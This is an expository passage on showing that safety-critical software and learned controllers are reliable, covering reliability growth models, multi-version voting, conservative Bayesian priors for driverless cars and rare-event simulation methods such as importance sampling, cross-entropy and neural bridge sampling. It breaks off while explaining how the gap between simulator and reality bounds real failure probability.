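Testers usually repair a program when it fails, and these repairs tend to lower its failure rate. Engineers use reliability growth models to fit a curve to this improvement and extend it, hoping to predict a failure rate far lower than anyone has measured.

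Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier NASA experiment. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, roughly following a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the mission requirement allows about 2.8 failures in 10^15 inputs. If the line is extended, the program would meet that requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take some 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a slow system with one input a minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, it would take 19 to 66 years. These estimates assume that the line stays straight across eleven orders of magnitude for which there is no data.

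Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving bugs that are harder to find and less worth fixing. They report that after 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of testing, a command and control system ran for 289 seconds on average before failing. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, it averaged 1,054 seconds. Total testing time had risen from about 22 times the average time to failure to about 70 times. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would appear only once in 5,000 years.

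The last repair may have introduced a new fault, and nothing in the earlier record limits how bad that fault could be. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety. His cautious alternative is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair, which is the zero-failure test again.

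### Three versions and a vote

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates by duplicating parts. The software equivalent is to have several teams write the same program separately and let a voter take the majority answer. With three versions, the vote goes wrong when at least two of them fail on the same input. If each fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the probability is

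3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3 in a trillion

A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 100 million hours, and the testing each version needs is feasible. But this failure rate assumes that the versions fail independently. If they do not, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

They also show that testing cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and shared failures occur once in 10 million hours. A hundred-year test would probably produce no shared failures, so the tester would conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Measuring how often two versions fail together requires observing the combined system for as long as a single system with the same requirement.

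In experiments on less reliable programs, separately written versions did not fail independently. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a later analysis of the same data, in which a vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the three had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable as a single version.

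Versions fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes and partly because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose one input in a hundred is hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. Multiplying these rates gives one joint failure in a million inputs, but the true rate is one in 10,000, because both versions fail only on hard inputs.

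### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how likely a system is to keep working, given that it has worked so far. They use Bayes' rule, which starts from a prior, meaning the assessor's beliefs before the test. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible failure rate *λ* by the chance that this rate would have produced the observed results, and then rescales everything to add up to one. A system with a constant failure rate survives *t*₀ hours with probability e^(−*λt*₀). If the assessor starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the updated belief is *t*₀e^(−*λt*₀), and averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over it gives

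P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a further million hours is one in 1,001.

An assessor who starts with stronger beliefs can end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would let someone conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to put that chance at 46% before the test, and in another at 49.9%, so the test added very little.

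They also considered what could justify strong prior beliefs. If a development method has met its target in *n* projects out of *n*, an assessor with no other information should put the probability that the next project meets its target at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. Mathematical proofs apply to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining such evidence with testing helps, but in their judgement not by the several orders of magnitude needed to meet the strictest requirements.

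They still thought the requirements were sensible. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering at least one failure in 30 years. They objected to certifying software on evidence that cannot show it meets the requirements. Regulators still disagree about whether to require statistical evidence. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation authorities ask for good development practice but no statistical demonstration that design faults are rare enough. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good practice and for independent checks that include statistical testing.

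The nuclear requirements are easier to test. At the Sizewell B power station in England, a software-based system shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran such a test after the licensing decision. The tests before that decision did not statistically represent real demands, and experts accepted a failure probability of one in 1,000 instead of the one in 10,000 first required. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough.

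In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the basic message of their earlier work. They explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They had never set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though other writers had credited them with one. Cheaper computers had meanwhile made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt from the number of trials to the test equipment and to whether the software that scores each run can detect a failure.

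### Does software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor reject the whole approach because the formulas assume the same probability of failure in every trial, which they argue is rarely true of software. Their simplest example is a program that always fails on its 65,536th run, when a counter overflows, but never before. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, enough to support a claim of less than one failure in 11,000 hours, but it will fail the next day. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each gives no assurance about the second hour.

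A careful tester can address some of this by making trials last as long as real use and sampling the whole operating distribution, including calendar dates. Drawing 35,040 hours at random from a four-year cycle would include about 24 on the leap day. A simulator can draw dates at random, but a test driver has to test on dates in the order they occur, and no one can sample a condition that nobody thought of. If the assumptions fail, the numbers in the table of trials are too small, and the strict limits are even harder to reach.

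Daniels and Tudor want developers to show that software is safe by other means before it enters service. Aviation has long worked that way for conventional programs, but there is much less to inspect in a learned controller.

### The least favourable prior

Supporters of Bayesian methods reply that assessors always know something before a test and should be able to use that knowledge. But Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed, so assessors often use a convenient formula instead. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard choices, such as a uniform prior, can make the result dangerously optimistic when the data contain few or no failures.

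In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the prior beliefs they are willing to defend, and the method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to driverless cars. The assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure probability per mile is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the limit *p* to be claimed. The assessor also states a failure rate so low that no real car could beat it, here one fatality in 10^15 miles.

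If no failure occurs in *n* miles, the least favourable prior has just two points. It puts the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − *θ* barely above *p*, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence that the rate is below *p* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

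Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles for the claim that a car is at least as safe as the average American driver. The zero-failure test requires 275 million miles. Their example uses a goal 100 times stricter than the claim and prior confidence of 10% or 90%. The table adds other values from the same formula.

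| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles if the goal is 100 times safer than the claim | Fatality-free miles if the goal is twice as safe as the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 943 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 540 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 137 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor with prior confidence of 90% needs only a quarter of the driving that the zero-failure test requires. At 95%, the assessor needs no test, because the prior already assumes the conclusion. Choosing 95% rather than 90% therefore removes 69 million miles of required driving.

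Either number would be hard to justify. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods, justifying 90% would require eight earlier products that had all met the goal. Confirming that just one of them had met it would require about 27 billion miles of testing without a failure. Zhao and colleagues suggest other grounds, such as simulation and a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means. These may be good reasons for confidence, but converting them into a percentage is a matter of judgement.

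With 90% prior confidence and the stricter goal, a single fatality raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. A conventional test that allowed for one failure would need 435 million. The requirement rises so much because the least favourable prior now gives the good car the lowest fatality rate considered possible, one in 10^15 miles, at which the fatality that occurred would have been almost impossible. Setting the confidence to 95% then gives *n* = ln[19 × 0.1 × *p* / (0.9 × 10^−15)] / *p* = 16.95 / *p*, or about 1.56 billion miles. This floor on the fatality rate has no effect when there are no fatalities, but after one, a floor of one in 10^12 miles would lower the requirement to about 920 million.

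With these prior statements from the assessor, the method also cannot support a limit stricter than *ε*, however much fatality-free driving is observed.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad show that a convenient prior can greatly reduce the number of failure-free trials that seem necessary. They ask how many failure-free demands would make an assessor 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. A uniform prior gives 4,602. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates and assume the least favourable distribution within each range. The answer rises to 46,861 with one choice of ranges and about 39,000 with another. Assuming a uniform shape within the ranges, without justification, had therefore removed the need for roughly nine tenths of the demands.

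A cautious prior does not protect against poor records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Salako and Muhammad consider a car's safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, even a deliberately cautious analysis can produce a dangerously optimistic claim.

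### Claiming less at a time

Bishop and colleagues consider a shorter period instead. Before a fleet is allowed to operate for a year, the useful question may be whether it will get through that year without a mishap. A claim about one year is far easier to support than a claim about the failure rate over the fleet's whole life. If the year passes safely, the record justifies a longer or larger operation. They call the period for which the risk stays acceptable the confidence horizon.

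The simplest version of the underlying calculation starts from the probability that the system will never cause the mishap, and makes the rest of the prior as unfavourable as possible. If that probability is 90% and the fleet has driven some distance safely, it has at least a 97% chance of driving the same distance again without a mishap, and at least a 93% chance of driving ten times as far. The chance of repeating the distance is at least 83% if the starting probability is 50%, and at least 48% if it is 10%.

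This suits a cautious rollout, but it has two limitations. First, a growing fleet covers the same distance in less time, so the horizon advances more slowly when measured in time than in distance. Second, with so simple a prior, one mishap reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, because it shows that the system can fail and the assessor has assumed nothing about how often. A learned controller on public roads will have mishaps, so its assessors would need a more detailed prior and would have to justify it.

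### Which claims are within reach

For most machines, direct testing can support a claim of at most one unsafe event in 100 or 1,000 trials, even for a robot arm that needs someone to put objects back by hand between trials. It can support one in 10,000 when trials are short or automatic, as at Sizewell B. A developer with a fleet running all year can support a claim of one in 100,000 hours, provided that the controller doesn't change during testing and its true rate of unsafe events is much lower than the claimed one.

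Showing that unsafe events occur in fewer than one in a million landings would take three million landings without one, which in practice means simulation. Showing a rate below one in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours, more than any physical test could cover before the aircraft enters service. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on 1,000 computers could complete those hours in about four months. Importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, can reduce the number of runs needed. With or without it, the claim about the real aircraft depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces the rare situations in which the controller fails.

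## How can failures too rare to observe be estimated in simulation?

In a simulator, the tester chooses the gusts, the sensor errors and the behaviour of other vehicles, so she can run the conditions most likely to cause failures more often than they occur in real life. This can reduce the number of runs needed from millions to thousands, but it can also produce a failure probability that looks precise and is far too low.

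### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) divides safety validation into three tasks. Falsification means finding any input that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest probability under the operating distribution. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often failures of all kinds occur.

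One failure disproves a claim that the controller never fails and gives the developer something to repair, but it doesn't show that the controller breaks its safety criterion, which allows failures at some rate. For a car in traffic, a search for failures will nearly always succeed, since other drivers can crash into even a well-driven car. A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence, because the search may have been poor. Only an estimate of the failure rate, or an upper bound on it, can be compared with a limit such as one in a billion, and both require the operating distribution.

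In their main example, Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from an approaching aircraft. The network missed the runway in 571 of the 999 simulated pictures their method chose. But they estimated its failure probability at only 0.58%, because the method had concentrated on conditions in which the network fails. Plain sampling, which draws conditions from the operating distribution and counts failures, would have found about six failures in 999 pictures.

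Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A separate program learns by trial and error which disturbances to apply at each step of the simulation. It earns a reward for causing a failure and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer used this method on their taxiing network. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, show its main limitation with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright while random torques push it. The rod can fall to either side, but adaptive stress testing concentrated on one. Finding failures on one side may be enough for a developer looking for a bug, but it leaves out much of the failure probability.

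Random testing can miss failures altogether. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested learned controllers for a simulated humanoid and a simulated car. In some cases, random testing found no catastrophic failure even with as much computing as training had used. They therefore used weaker versions of the same controllers, which failed more often, to learn which situations were dangerous. Testing the final controllers in those situations exposed failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing. The method works best if the final controller still fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker ones.

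### Importance sampling

Uesato and colleagues could still estimate failure probabilities because they corrected for their choice of situations. This correction is the basis of importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of condition *x* in real use, and *q*(*x*) its density under the distribution that the tester samples from, which statisticians call the proposal. After *n* runs, the estimated failure probability is

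(1/*n*) Σ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), summing over the runs that failed.

If the tester simulates a condition 1,000 times more often than it occurs, each failure under that condition counts for one thousandth.

Suppose the only disturbance is a gust whose strength *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the controller fails when *x* exceeds 4, its failure probability is 3.17 in 100,000, and 1,000 samples drawn from this distribution would contain no failures 97% of the time.

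The tester instead draws 1,000 gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that about half of them cause a failure. The ratio of the two densities is

*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = exp(8 − 4*x*)

A failure at *x* = 4 therefore gets a weight of 0.000335, and one at *x* = 5 gets 0.0000061, because gusts that strong are much rarer in real use. Adding the weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate close to 3.17 in 100,000.

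The relative error is the standard error divided by the true value. Here the mean squared weight, counting safe runs as zero, is e^16 × P(*x* > 8), which is 5.51 times the square of the failure probability. The relative error is therefore √(4.51/1,000), or about 7%. Plain sampling has a relative error of √((1 − *p*)/(*pn*)), where *p* is now the failure probability. It would need about 7 million samples to reach the same relative error.

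According to Corso and colleagues, estimating a failure probability of one in a billion with a 10% relative error takes 100 billion plain simulation runs. That is over 30 times as many as the zero-failure test needs to support an upper limit of one in a billion, because the estimate requires about a hundred failures.

A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in real use. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give it exactly. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods try to learn an approximation from earlier runs.

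### When half the failures are missing

Now suppose the controller also fails when *x* is below −4. The true failure probability doubles to 6.33 in 100,000, but a tester who still centres her samples on 4 will again estimate about 3.17 in 100,000, with a reported error of 7%.

In theory the estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over endless repetitions. But the proposal produces a sample below −4 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion draws. Such a sample would have a weight of at least 26 billion, enough for that one run to offset all the earlier underestimates. With 1,000 samples, the true standard error is about a million times the failure probability. The tester cannot see this because she calculates the error from samples that all came from one side.

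Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. The controller fails when the sampled value is above *γ* or below −*kγ*, with *k* between 0 and 3, and the tester centres her samples on *γ*. Unless she takes an enormous number of samples, the estimate approaches the probability of only the failures above *γ*, and the reported error is usually small.

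When *k* is less than 1, the side she misses is the more likely one. For example, if the controller fails above 4 or below −3, the true failure probability is 138 in 100,000, but the estimate is still about 3.17 in 100,000, too low by a factor of 44.

A tester who knows about both sides can fix this by drawing each gust from a distribution centred on 4 or on −4, with equal probability, which brings the error back to 7% with the same 1,000 samples. In general, the proposal has to cover the most likely failure in each separate part of the failure region. Arief and colleagues call these failures dominating points. They are easy to list when there is only one gust, but a driving simulation may have hundreds of random quantities, and the tester has to run it to discover the dangerous combinations.

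### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a proposal by moving gradually towards failure. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre, and a score for how close each run came to failing. The method then works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current proposal.
2. Set a provisional failure threshold that only the worst runs pass, such as the worst 1%, but never beyond the real threshold.
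3. Refit the proposal to those runs, using importance weights.
4. Repeat until the provisional threshold reaches the real one, and then draw a final set of runs to estimate the failure probability.

With one-sided gusts, a large first batch would set the provisional threshold at about 2.33, which 1% of gusts exceed. The average gust above that threshold is 2.67, so the second batch is centred there. More than 1% of the second batch exceeds the real threshold of 4, so that threshold now applies, and the next centre is 4.23. The method therefore finds a good proposal in two rounds, without anyone specifying where failures begin.

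*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to two learned driving controllers, one of which used camera images. The simulated car shared a 2 km stretch of Californian motorway with five others. About 500 random quantities described the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles, the last of which were learned from recordings of real traffic. The safety score for each run was its shortest time to collision. Under the learned proposal distribution, the other cars tended to box the tested car in, and those behind it drove about 20% faster.

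O'Kelly and colleagues report that this produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. That comparison leaves out the simulations used to learn the proposal. For the controller without a camera, they learned the proposal from 100 batches of 5,000 runs, then used another 100,000 runs to estimate the chance of a time to collision below 0.14 seconds. The estimate was 19.8 in a million, with a standard error of 8.9. A plain sample of 1.3 million runs gave 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. Scaling that error to 600,000 runs, the total that the cross-entropy method used, gives 4.5 in a million, so plain sampling would have been about twice as precise with the same number of runs.

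The method was more useful for the camera-based controller. Learning took only 20,000 runs, and the 50,000 runs for the estimate gave a standard error of 18 in a million, compared with 46 in a million for plain sampling with the same final number of runs. Saving runs also mattered more because simulations with camera images ran about 15 times slower.

The method can miss failures if its family of distributions is too simple. For example, a single normal distribution cannot have peaks at both 4 and −4. In one of Arief and colleagues' examples, which had two dominating points, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution underestimated the failure probability by about 50%, even though its estimated error was below 5% over most of the range they tested. Allowing two peaks largely solved the problem, but a tester who doesn't know how many kinds of failure exist can't be sure that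 two are enough.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A car that crashes into another vehicle must first come within 10 metres of it, then 5, then 1. The failure probability is the chance of reaching the first step, multiplied by the chance of reaching each later step from the one before.

The tester simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failure, and makes altered copies of them. The alterations must preserve the relative probabilities of conditions under the operating distribution. She then repeats the process with a threshold closer to failure. If a tenth of the runs reach the threshold at each of five stages, the last threshold being failure itself, the estimated failure probability is one in 100,000. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, or 5,000 in total, the relative error would be about 21%.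 Plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs to match that.

In practice, the copies are not independent. If the alterations are small, the copies stay close to their originals, and splitting may never find a kind of failure that no early run came close to. In Arief and colleagues' example, splitting underestimated the failure probability by 30–40%.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, compared splitting with plain sampling on simulated rockets landing in gusty wind and on three learned controllers. Each estimate used between 50,000 and 100,000 runs. Splitting reduced the typical error for one rocket from 105% to 18%. It hardly helped with the two learned controllers for a racing game, and it was worse than plain sampling for the third, which drives a car up a hill.

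### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues designed neural bridge sampling for problems where splitting works poorly. Instead of keeping or discarding each run, as splitting does, it gives a safe run a weight of exp(−*β* × distance from failure). The weighted runs follow the operating distribution when *β* is zero, and the weight shifts towards failures as *β* grows.

Each time *β* increases, the program copies promising runs and then adjusts their conditions. It chooses adjustments by calculating which small changes would bring a run closer to failure, and it also accounts for how likely the new conditions are. The ratio between the total weights at successive values of *β* corresponds to one step in splitting. A neural network transforms the conditions so that successive distributions overlap more, which makes these ratios easier to estimate. To get the failure probability, the program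 multiplies the ratios together and applies a final correction for the runs that are still safe.

The table gives the typical error of each method as a percentage of the true failure probability, calculated from the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report over ten repetitions. The last column shows how many times more runs plain sampling would need to match neural bridge sampling.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling | Saving in runs |
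|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car, learned | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% | 2.6 times |
| First rocket, conventional | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% | 108 times |
| Second rocket, conventional | 24 | 29% | 12% | 9% | 11 times |
| AttentionAgentRacer, learned | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% | 4.8 times |
| WorldModelRacer, learned | about 0.95 | 98% | 90% | 35% | 7.8 times |

The savings were much smaller for the learned controllers than for the first rocket. In theory, the advantage over plain sampling grows roughly in proportion to 1/(*p*(ln *p*)²), where *p* is the probability of failure, so it would be about 3,000 times greater at one failure in a billion than at one in 100,000. This assumes the program explores the conditions thoroughly at every step, which is hard when the failure region has an irregular shape.

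The hill-climbing car had such a region. Other researchers had formally verified that its neural network reached the required score from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover. It then failed at a rate of 1.6 per 100,000 runs.

The two racing controllers show why a performance test can't replace this kind of estimate. Both steer from pictures of the track, and their average scores were almost identical, 903 and 899. But the one with the higher average was about 2.6 times as likely to score below 150, which Sinha and colleagues counted as a failure. In two million plain runs of each controller, it failed roughly 50 times and the other roughly 19. Each run took up to a minute, so two million runs could take almost four years on one computer.

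### Bayesian safety validation

When each simulation is expensive, it can help to build a cheap statistical model of where the controller fails. Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at every untested point from the results nearby and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, chooses three new simulations in every round:

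- one where the prediction is very uncertain, to look for unknown failures;
- one near the predicted boundary between failure and success, to locate the boundary more precisely;
- one inside the predicted failure region, drawn according to how likely the conditions are in real use.

After the last round, the software evaluates the fast model on a fine grid and weights each point by its probability in real use. Unlike the versions of cross-entropy and splitting described above, this method works even when each simulation returns only success or failure, with no score for how close it came to failing.

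The runway network's 999 simulations came from 333 such rounds and varied two conditions, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The estimate stabilized after just over 400 simulations. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 simulations, giving a relative error of roughly 40%.

No one knows the runway network's true failure probability, so the main evidence of accuracy comes from three artificial problems with known answers. Bayesian safety validation reached a low error within 1,000 evaluations on each, while plain sampling needed several orders of magnitude more. On the problem that was hardest to explore, which had two separate square failure regions, the method's error was 0.7% after 999 evaluations. Fitting the same model to points chosen randomly or on a regular grid gave errors of 17–27%.

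Only two quantities varied in each of these problems. A fine grid over ten quantities would have too many points to evaluate, and the computing time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations. The runway study also tested single pictures rather than a closed loop, so its 0.58% is not the chance of a bad landing. Xwing, the company that developed the network, used the method to supplement its FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft.

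### Choosing each disturbance as the run unfolds

In a closed loop, new disturbances arrive at every step, so the number of random quantities grows with the length of the run. A simulated F-16 fighter with six sensor errors at each of 200 steps has 1,200 per run. Learning a single proposal for all of them is very hard. A state-dependent proposal is a smaller network that takes the current state as input and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance only. The weight of a complete run is the product of the density ratios at every step.

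Corso and colleagues trained such proposals with methods from reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error. They tested them on the pendulum, using 50,000 runs per estimate. When the random torques could take any value, a single proposal learned to push the rod over on only one side, and the estimated failure probability was 51% too low. Using two proposals, each specialized in one side, gave an average error of 10%, compared with 103% for plain sampling.

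*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a more stable way to train the network. The program keeps a collection of simulated runs and repeatedly proposes a replacement for each. It tends to accept replacements that are closer to failure or more probable in real use, relative to how often the network would generate them. The network then learns to imitate the current collection. The program scores runs on a smooth scale of closeness to failure, rather than only as safe or failed, so it can make progress before it has found any failures.

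They tested it on four systems with conventional controllers. Every estimate used 50,000 runs, and the table gives average errors over ten repetitions.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Earlier reinforcement-learning method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
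| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Plain sampling needs four times as many runs to halve its error, so it would need roughly 9 to 180 times as many runs as the new method to reach the same error. In the F-16 failures, the learned disturbances distorted the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

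On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method again found failures on only one side. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a standard deviation of just 5 percentage points across the ten repetitions. A tester who saw the repetitions agree would have become more confident in the wrong answer. On the two aircraft problems, the earlier reinforcement-learning method's estimates were 91% too low on average.

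In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and add almost nothing to training, so the researchers removed them from the data and connected the critical moments that remained. A real automated car then drove on motorway and urban test tracks while its software reacted to the simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

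### An upper bound from Deep-PrAE

Arief and colleagues address the danger of underestimation with Deep-PrAE, a method that aims for an upper bound on the failure probability instead of a best estimate. An upper bound is enough to check a safety criterion.

The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination that is at least as extreme in every respect. So if a simulated combination is safe, the whole box of milder combinations is safe too. The tester treats everything outside these boxes as a failure. This region contains all the real failures and usually some safe conditions as well, so its probability is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

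In the one-sided gust example, suppose the strongest gust the controller survived in testing was 3.9. Counting every stronger gust as a failure gives a bound of 4.8 in 100,000, about one and a half times the true value. If the tester had tried no gusts below −1 in the other direction, she would also have to count all of those as failures, and her bound would jump to about 16%. The gap in her testing would then be obvious from the result, instead of making the controller look safer.

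With many disturbances, the boxes form a jagged region with thousands of corners, and a good proposal needs a centre for each dominating point. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network to separate safe conditions from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until every condition it labels safe lies inside the boxes. Unlike the simulator, the network has a known formula, so optimization software can find all the dominating points of the region the network marks as dangerous. Importance sampling with a centre at each of these points then estimates the region's probability without overlooking a separate part of it. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to many distributions other than the normal one.

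In Arief and colleagues' artificial example with two dominating points, the upper bounds were always above the true value, even though the first-stage runs came from the cross-entropy version that missed half the failure probability. They also tested a car that used a standard hand-written rule, not a learned controller, to follow another car whose driver accelerated and braked at random. Using the boxes directly produced 5,644 dominating points, and the neural network reduced them to 42. Checking whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds, and they estimated that plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

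The monotonicity assumption is plausible for that rule, since harder braking by the car in front leaves less room, but it is much less convincing for a learned controller. Moss and colleagues found several separate failure regions in the runway network, with successful detections in between. A network may work in fog and in darkness but fail in a certain kind of low sun that is no more extreme than either. If a controller can fail in a milder condition but succeed in a harsher one, the boxes may contain real failures, and the bound can be too low.

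### Checking for failures that the method missed

Researchers test these methods mostly on failures common enough for plain sampling to find, because they need a reliable estimate to compare against. Delecki and colleagues obtained theirs from 10 million plain runs per system, and Sinha and colleagues used 50 million for the rockets and the hill-climbing car. A similar check for a failure rate of one in a billion would take at least 100 billion runs. For failures that rare, the evidence that the methods work comes from artificial problems with known answers and from the methods' success on more common failures.

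A tester can still use plain runs to bound the probability of failures that her proposal has missed. A failure in a region that the proposal almost never samples has a very large weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so it is easy to recognize. If *n* plain runs produce no such failure, the rule for zero-failure tests gives 95% confidence that the missed failures have a total probability below about 3/*n*. In the two-sided gust example, 100,000 plain runs would have a 96% chance of including a failure below −4, which would expose the mistake. Adaptive stress testing could expose it sooner, since a single failure on the neglected side would be enough.

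Bounding the rate of missed failures at one in a billion this way again takes three billion plain runs, which importance sampling was meant to avoid. With fewer runs, the tester needs another reason to believe that the proposal covers every important kind of failure, such as monotonicity or a detailed understanding of the controller. That reason may be easy to give for a hand-written rule with a few inputs, but a neural network that steers from camera images has far more ways to fail, and its developers rarely know them all.

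## What does a simulated result prove about the real machine?

Importance sampling can estimate a simulated aircraft's failure probability to within a few per cent of its true value, but the real aircraft may still fail a thousand times as often. The simulation gap is the difference between how the closed loop behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in reality. This gap can be small enough for the simulator to estimate the success rate well and still make its safety estimate almost worthless.

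### Where simulators go wrong

Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from wrong physics and wrong sensor readings. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) name lighting, object textures, friction and contact forces as things that simulators of robot arms get wrong. Learned controllers can be sensitive to such errors.

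Other people are harder to simulate than friction because they react to the car. A driver who sees a car hesitate may pull out in front of it, but a recording of that driver replayed in a simulator does the same thing whatever the car does. O'Kelly and colleagues learned their simulated drivers' styles from recorded traffic, which shows how people drive around each other. People may drive differently around an automated car.

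A simulator can also model each situation correctly but produce them in the wrong proportions, with too few night landings, for example. A tester who knows the true proportions can correct this by reweighting the existing runs, as in importance sampling, but reweighting cannot add situations that the simulator never produces.

### A gap of one in a hundred

A single number can cover all these errors. The total variation distance between simulated and real runs is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any one event. Since "an unsafe event occurs" is one of those events,

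real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + total variation distance

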